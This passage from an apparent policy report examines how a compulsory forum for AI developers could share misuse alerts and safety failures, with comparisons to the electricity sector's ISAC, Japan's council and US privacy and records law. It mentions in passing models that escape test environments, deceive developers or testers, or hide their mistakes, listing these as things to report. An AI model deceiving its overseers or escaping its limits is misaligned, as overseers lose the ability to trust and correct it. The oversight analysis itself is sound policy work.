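| Hersman | A new national security center | Leading developers and agencies | No | Cleared staff, with edited versions for others |
| Banerjee and Aarne | An ISAC set up by Homeland Security | Five developers, four cloud companies and four agencies | Not specified | All members |
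| Frontier Model Forum | Existing bodies | Its six members, with others later | Only narrow incident reports | Other members; government sharing still under discussion |

All four designs would work poorly against a dangerous user who moves between chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues' reports describe what a model can do, not who has misused it. Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of the center and separate the center from domestic law enforcement. This protects privacy but makes it hard to tell the police whom to look for. Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on people who attack a model, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement may not cover someone who only asks a model questions.

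### Regulator, intelligence agency or independent host

A regulator can demand missing reports and punish companies that withhold them, but companies will be less candid with a regulator, as they are in other industries.

O'Brien and colleagues compared four possible government hosts and found no obvious choice. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had already collected compulsory reports from AI developers. CAISI had technical expertise but no power to punish. CISA had exchanged warnings with companies, and the Energy Department had classified laboratories. The White House has since put the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle, although *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, by horizonlaunchpad, describes the Treasury as relatively new to AI.

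Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal or misuse models. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub for information on AI risks, working with CAISI. But few people at the companies could read an intelligence agency's classified information. Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and limited to US citizens, which many AI researchers are not. A cleared security officer might learn of an attack and be unable to explain it to the engineers who have to stop it. Companies may also suspect an intelligence agency of keeping a newly reported weakness for its own use.

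A forum run as a private nonprofit could hire faster and might be easier to trust, but it might still be bound by the rules that apply to government. American online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the center was a government body or agent, so it had conducted a search under the Constitution when it opened a user's email. A court could rule the same way on a private AI forum with a similar legal role.

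CAISI looks like the best of these hosts for the forum's daily work because it understands the models and can't fine anyone. It would need a secure room for classified briefings and a separate body to check whether companies report everything they should. Without that body, the forum would depend on companies' goodwill, as voluntary exchange does now.

### An ISAC inside an enforcer

American electricity companies already share information through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which runs the center, is a private organisation with legal power to enforce reliability standards, and it can fine companies more than $1 million a day for each violation. E-ISAC is separate from NERC's enforcement staff, and its code of conduct forbids its employees from passing them what companies share.

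Joining the E-ISAC is voluntary, but a NERC standard requires companies that run important parts of the grid to report certain cyber incidents to the E-ISAC and CISA. They must report an incident within one hour of deciding that it qualifies, and a qualifying attempt that failed by the end of the next day. In the first notice, a company only has to include what it knows about what the attack affected, how the attacker got in, and how far the attacker got.

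An earlier version of the standard covered only attacks that compromised or disrupted important operations. Companies reported none in 2015 or 2016, although a federal response team dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the wider energy sector in 2016. Federal regulators concluded that the threshold was too high and ordered NERC to include attempted attacks, a change that took effect in 2021. California's AI law has a similarly high threshold, which lawmakers could lower without first waiting through years of reports that list no incidents.

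The E-ISAC shows that companies can be required to report to a body that passes warnings to their competitors, and that an enforcer can keep this body separate from its enforcement staff. Companies may not fully trust the separation, since the same parent organization pays both groups of staff. Many electricity companies serve different areas, so they also have less to fear from each other than AI developers do.

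### Japan's council

Japan's active cyber defence law of May 2025 requires operators of designated infrastructure, roughly 250 companies in sectors such as power, rail and banking, to report certain intrusions to the government. If a company fails to report an intrusion, officials can order it to, and can seek a fine if it disobeys.

The same law creates a council where agencies share information with infrastructure operators and technology suppliers. Companies join voluntarily, but members take on legal duties. They must keep the council's secrets, with criminal penalties for leaks, and supply information the council requests unless they have a good reason to refuse. In return, they can receive government analysis that isn't public.

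The council's power to ask follow-up questions would be useful for AI, because a reporting form set in advance by law can't cover every question that a new kind of failure will raise. If one developer reports that its agents escaped from a test environment, a council could ask the other developers whether they have seen the same thing, and they would have to answer.

Japan's law gave the government until late November 2026 to start the council, so the council has almost no record yet. Voluntary membership may also work better in Japan, where companies often follow official requests that have no legal force. An American AI law would probably have to compel attendance too, or a developer could avoid the questions by staying away.

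### Which developers have to join

Most proposals start with the companies that train the strongest models. This keeps the forum small enough for people to know each other, and large developers can afford the staff to take part. But an abuser banned by the leading companies can go to a smaller one outside the forum.

A law could give small developers a lighter duty. They would receive warnings, check them against their own accounts and report confirmed matches, but they wouldn't have to attend monthly meetings or write long analyses. The burden would then depend on how often they found a dangerous user.

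Computing power is an easy threshold to apply, but O'Brien and colleagues call it a rough stand-in for what a model can do. Smaller models catch up, and extra software can give an existing model new abilities. Regulators could instead test the abilities directly. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, an executive order of June 2026 tells the NSA and CISA to use classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking skill to be "covered". That makes sense for a voluntary scheme, but a company can't easily plan for a legal duty that depends on a secret threshold. A compulsory law would therefore need at least a public notice to each company that crosses the threshold.

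Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, usually can't see who uses the copies, so they have no account details to share. They can still report dangerous abilities and weaknesses, ideally before release, because they can't recall a model afterwards. The companies that rent out computers to run these models know more about the users. Banerjee and Aarne include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as data center operators, and a compulsory forum would have good reason to include them too.

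Congress can require foreign developers to join as a condition of selling in the United States, but it would be unwise to share all the forum's information with them. A Chinese lab that received a warning about distillation, for example, could learn which of its accounts American members had noticed. The forum could send such a company urgent safety warnings but exclude it from discussions of espionage. British and other allied developers could get wider access, though export controls would still limit what American members could tell them.

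### What members must, may and must not disclose

A duty to share "safety information" would leave each company to decide what that means. A workable law would probably need three lists, each short enough for an engineer to remember.

| Must disclose | May disclose | Must not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attempts to cause mass harm, with details that let others recognise the user | Near misses and signals the company doesn't yet understand | Prices, customer lists and release dates |
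| Theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt | New safety tests and repairs | Model designs and training data |
| A model that escapes its limits or deceives its developer in a serious way | Early findings about another company's model | Instructions that would help someone make a weapon |
| Weaknesses that probably affect other developers' models | Opinions about causes | Personal details that recipients don't need |

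O'Brien and colleagues would bar details of model design, training data and training techniques from reports, because they are commercially sensitive and thieves would want them. The ban would keep most capability information out of the forum, but it would also stop a developer from explaining that a particular training technique leads models to hide their mistakes, which its rivals need to know. The law could let the developer describe the technique to a few of the host's technical staff, who would send the other developers a test for the problem. If the test failed to catch the problem in some models, the host could ask permission to reveal more.

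Besides raising competition concerns, sharing information about weapons can carry legal risks. Hersman points out that a company may break export control laws by passing on findings that could help someone build a weapon, so staying silent is legally safer. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model might work out classified nuclear information, and the tester could then commit a crime by mishandling it. A forum needs explicit permission for these reports and a secure way to send them.

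Deadlines should match what a company can know at the time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company has already found the cause. That is a good argument against requiring a full report within a day, but not against requiring a short first notice. A developer could have an hour to send confirmed details of an immediate threat, 72 hours to describe what happened and 30 days to explain why. The rule for telephone companies has a similar sequence.

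Drafting these rules can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure organisations to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA's draft rule would have covered an estimated 300,000 organisations, and companies complained that it was vague and overlapped with dozens of other rules. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reported in June that CISA was still collecting comments and had no date for a final rule. An AI law for ten companies should be easier to write, especially if Congress settles the main definitions itself.

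### Named or anonymous reports

Wei and Heim distinguish anonymous reports, where nobody knows the author, from confidential ones, where only the receiving body knows. Confidential reports suit a small forum better because the host can ask the author questions and check whether they have fixed the problem. The host can also pass other members' questions to the author and return the answers.

Members will sometimes guess who wrote an anonymous report. The rules should also let a company give its name if it wants its engineers to talk directly to a rival's. Anonymity matters little for an urgent alert about a user. It matters more when a company reports a model's failure, because customers and investors could care a great deal which company it was, and other developers can usually learn the lesson without knowing.

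### Candour and punishment

Protecting every report from punishment would encourage candour, but a reckless developer could then escape punishment by confessing first.

The 2022 cyber reporting law is a fairly good model for protecting companies that report. Governments may not regulate or punish a company using information obtained solely from its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. Governments can still use the same facts if they find them elsewhere. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand it over. CISA can pass what it gets from a subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, so a company has more protection if it reports on time than if it waits for a subpoena.

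Lawmakers could exclude crimes and deliberate violations from an AI forum's protections, as aviation does. Protection should also end if a company files a false report, or learns of a serious danger through the forum and does nothing about it. Otherwise a developer could ignore warnings for years and then tell a court that they were confidential.

Such rules don't stop investigators from using a report to decide where to look. The electricity sector's separation of information sharing from enforcement is meant to prevent this, but it can also keep enforcers from learning about failures they should know about. A panel outside the host could decide when a failure is serious enough to refer to enforcers, using written criteria and recording each decision. Companies would still worry about the panel, but less than about an official who could decide alone.

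### Users named in reports

A misuse report can seriously harm an innocent person. Some people ask chatbots about poisons and viruses because they write novels, study medicine or worry about their children. If several companies close someone's accounts because of a shared report, that person may never learn why.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, ten of them are planning mass murder, and a filter catches all ten but also flags one innocent user in 100,000. The filter will flag about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the users it flags are planning mass murder. A person therefore has to review each case before it reaches the forum. Each recipient should also make its own decision about the case, as banks must on Singapore's COSMIC platform.

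American privacy law protects the contents of messages more strictly than account details. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which is not fully settled, a company may give a rival a user's network address but generally not the user's conversations. It may give both to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A forum could likewise give rivals only what they need to find an account, and give police more when lives are at risk. European users would have further rights under European law.

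Members can compare account details without circulating a list of names by using a shared formula to turn each detail, such as a card number, into a code and checking whether their codes match. Simple codes offer weak protection, because someone could run every possible network address through the formula to find a match. A secret key held by the host, or a method that reveals only the matches, would be safer. Members should also delete codes that don't match. Users who are wrongly listed need someone to appeal to.

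Lawmakers should be careful about ordering companies to search every conversation, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent under the Constitution, and a court could then throw out the evidence. The existing law on child abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look, but this again gives companies a reason to look less.

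### Checking for missing reports

An auditor can test for withheld reports without reading innocent people's conversations, because companies already keep records of the accounts they close. If an auditor checks 100 accounts that a developer closed for serious misuse and finds that it reported only 80, the developer has to explain why it didn't report the other 20.

Counting the abusers that nobody noticed is harder. Suppose company A has caught 40 dangerous users who have accounts with both A and B, and company B has caught 30, with 12 people on both lists. B has caught 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B catches 30% of all such users, its list of 30 implies a total of about 100. Together the companies have caught 58, so about 42 remain uncaught. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too low if both companies catch the same careless people, but even a rough figure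 is more useful than a count of reports.

Auditors could also plant test accounts that behave like dangerous users and see how many the company reports. This would measure detection directly, including at companies that have little interest in looking for such users. The tests would have to be secret, and auditors would need a quick way to call off the police when a test account is reported.

### What the government owes in return

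A compulsory forum should place legal duties on agencies as well as companies. CISA's classified sharing under its earlier programme fell to zero in 2024, and nothing in the programme's design required it to continue.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls two-way sharing a well-established practice but accepts that agencies must hold back some intelligence to protect their sources. Hersman suggests using the "tear line", an old intelligence practice in which analysts write a less secret version of a report so that more people can read it. The law could require agencies to provide a tear-line version of every warning about an attack on a member, or a written reason for refusing, which an inspector general could review.

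Replies need deadlines too. The host could confirm receipt of each urgent notice within an hour and tell the company within a week what it had done. Police could have a few hours to ask for a warning to be delayed so that a suspect doesn't flee. After that, the warning would go out unless a senior official extended the delay. Otherwise, a busy agency could block every alert just by not answering. The host could also publish each year how many warnings it received, how many it passed on and how long it took.

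To reassure companies, the law should also bar agencies from using reported weaknesses for their own hacking. Intelligence officials would probably object that they might lose a valuable opportunity.

An office with these deadlines has to operate around the clock. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes about ten staff, which would be most of the 15 that O'Brien and colleagues propose.

### Open meetings and public records

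A forum that discusses unrepaired weaknesses can't meet in public, but American law often requires government advisory groups to do so. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice and the group includes outsiders. The agency must normally announce the meetings, admit the public, keep records and choose a fair balance of members. A group that only exchanges facts falls outside the Act. An AI forum could start by only exchanging facts and come under the Act once its members recommended government action.

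The Department of Homeland Security can avoid this because the Homeland Security Act lets its secretary exempt the department's committees. It used this exemption for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where companies and agencies discussed threats to power, water and other services, and for an AI Safety and Security Board, according to its *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). As safeguards, CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2023) allowed the council to meet only when a designated federal officer called a meeting, and required that officer or a trained substitute to make sure that everyone followed the rules.

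The Trump administration abruptly ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025, Smart Cities Dive reported. In mid-2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). ANCHOR-CI is exempt from open-meeting rules, which CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* mistakenly called a key difference from CIPAC. Every secretary had also exempted CIPAC since it began in 2006, according to the department's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

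The differences that matter more for AI are in how ANCHOR-CI and CIPAC work. CISA now approves the members, whereas companies used to choose their own representatives, and ANCHOR-CI has dropped CIPAC's liability protection, according to HIPAA Journal. Companies valued that protection, though it isn't clear how strong it was, since the section of the Homeland Security Act behind the exemption doesn't mention antitrust law. ANCHOR-CI can also set up councils for industries that span several sectors, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, so AI developers could perhaps have one without a new law. CISA must publish an agenda for each meeting, AFCEA noted, which gives outsiders a little information without exposing the discussion.

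Such a council could start quickly, but it couldn't compel anyone to attend or disclose, and a later secretary could abolish it as easily as CIPAC was abolished. The planned AI-ISAC has the same weakness. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials were still circulating a draft memo about it and had no timeline. A forum needs its own statute if developers are to rely on it for years.

The Freedom of Information Act is a separate problem because it lets anyone request records from federal agencies. O'Brien and colleagues would rely on the Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. But a requester could argue that an account of a model deceiving its testers isn't commercial information.

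Congress can remove any doubt that the reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act by saying so in the statute, as it did for cyber incident reports in 2022. Existing protection for critical infrastructure information would not be enough, because it covers only what companies submit voluntarily. If Congress made reporting compulsory without adding an exemption, companies could end up with less protection than they have now. The exemption should cover individual reports but not totals, missed deadlines or actions taken, so that the public can still judge the forum.

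### A biological weapons case, hour by hour

Suppose a reviewer at company A reads a conversation that a filter has flagged. For two weeks, a man has been asking small questions about how to make a virus spread more easily, each of which looks like coursework. He has also asked company B about laboratory methods and company C, a start-up, about suppliers, and he runs an open-weight model on a rented computer. Each company knows only about his use of its own service.

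The table compares a voluntary group of large developers, a law that requires a report to one agency within 24 hours, and a compulsory forum with the features described above. The times are invented, on the assumption that everyone works quickly and in good faith.

| Time | Voluntary club | Report to one agency | Compulsory forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | A confirms the danger and closes the account | A confirms the danger and closes the account | A confirms the danger, blocks risky answers and alerts the forum's duty desk |
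| 10:30 | A's lawyers ask whether the club's agreement covers him | A's lawyers begin the report | The desk calls the FBI, which has two hours to request a delay |
| 12:30 | No decision | Draft report | B, C and the cloud companies receive coded account details |
| 15:00 | A tells B how he split up his questions, without identifying him | A files the report | B and C have found his accounts, and the FBI has all three parts |
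| Wednesday 10:00 | B improves its filter and may find him | An analyst reads the report and calls the FBI | Police are looking for him, and DNA suppliers have a warning |
| Friday 10:00 | C still knows nothing | The FBI is asking other companies for records | A explains how its filter missed him for two weeks |

In the voluntary forum, the man learns at ten o'clock that someone has noticed him, and the police hear about him only if company A decides to call them. A probably would call in a case this frightening. The greater weakness is that company C isn't a member and keeps answering his questions. Company B learns something useful about its filter but gets no quick way to find him.

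If the report goes to one agency, the police are certain to hear about it. But the agency has no duty to warn B and C and may not know that he uses them, so both may keep helping him while the FBI works out where to send its requests. California's current law probably wouldn't even require the report, because he hasn't hurt anyone and no model has deceived its developer.

The forum is faster because A doesn't have to decide whom to tell, and the desk can combine three sets of questions that look much less alarming on their own. Mistakes also spread faster. If the person asking turns out to be a vaccine researcher with careless habits, he may lose access to every major chatbot by mid-afternoon and be visited by the FBI that evening. The desk would then have to correct the record with every company as quickly as it had sent the warning.

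The forum can also fail at the start. If A's filter had missed him, or A had cut its review team to save money, nobody would have alerted the desk. C may have no one on duty to read the alert. The cloud company might find his card number and shut down the rented computer, but if he has already copied the open-weight model to a machine at home, he can keep asking it questions without any company seeing them.
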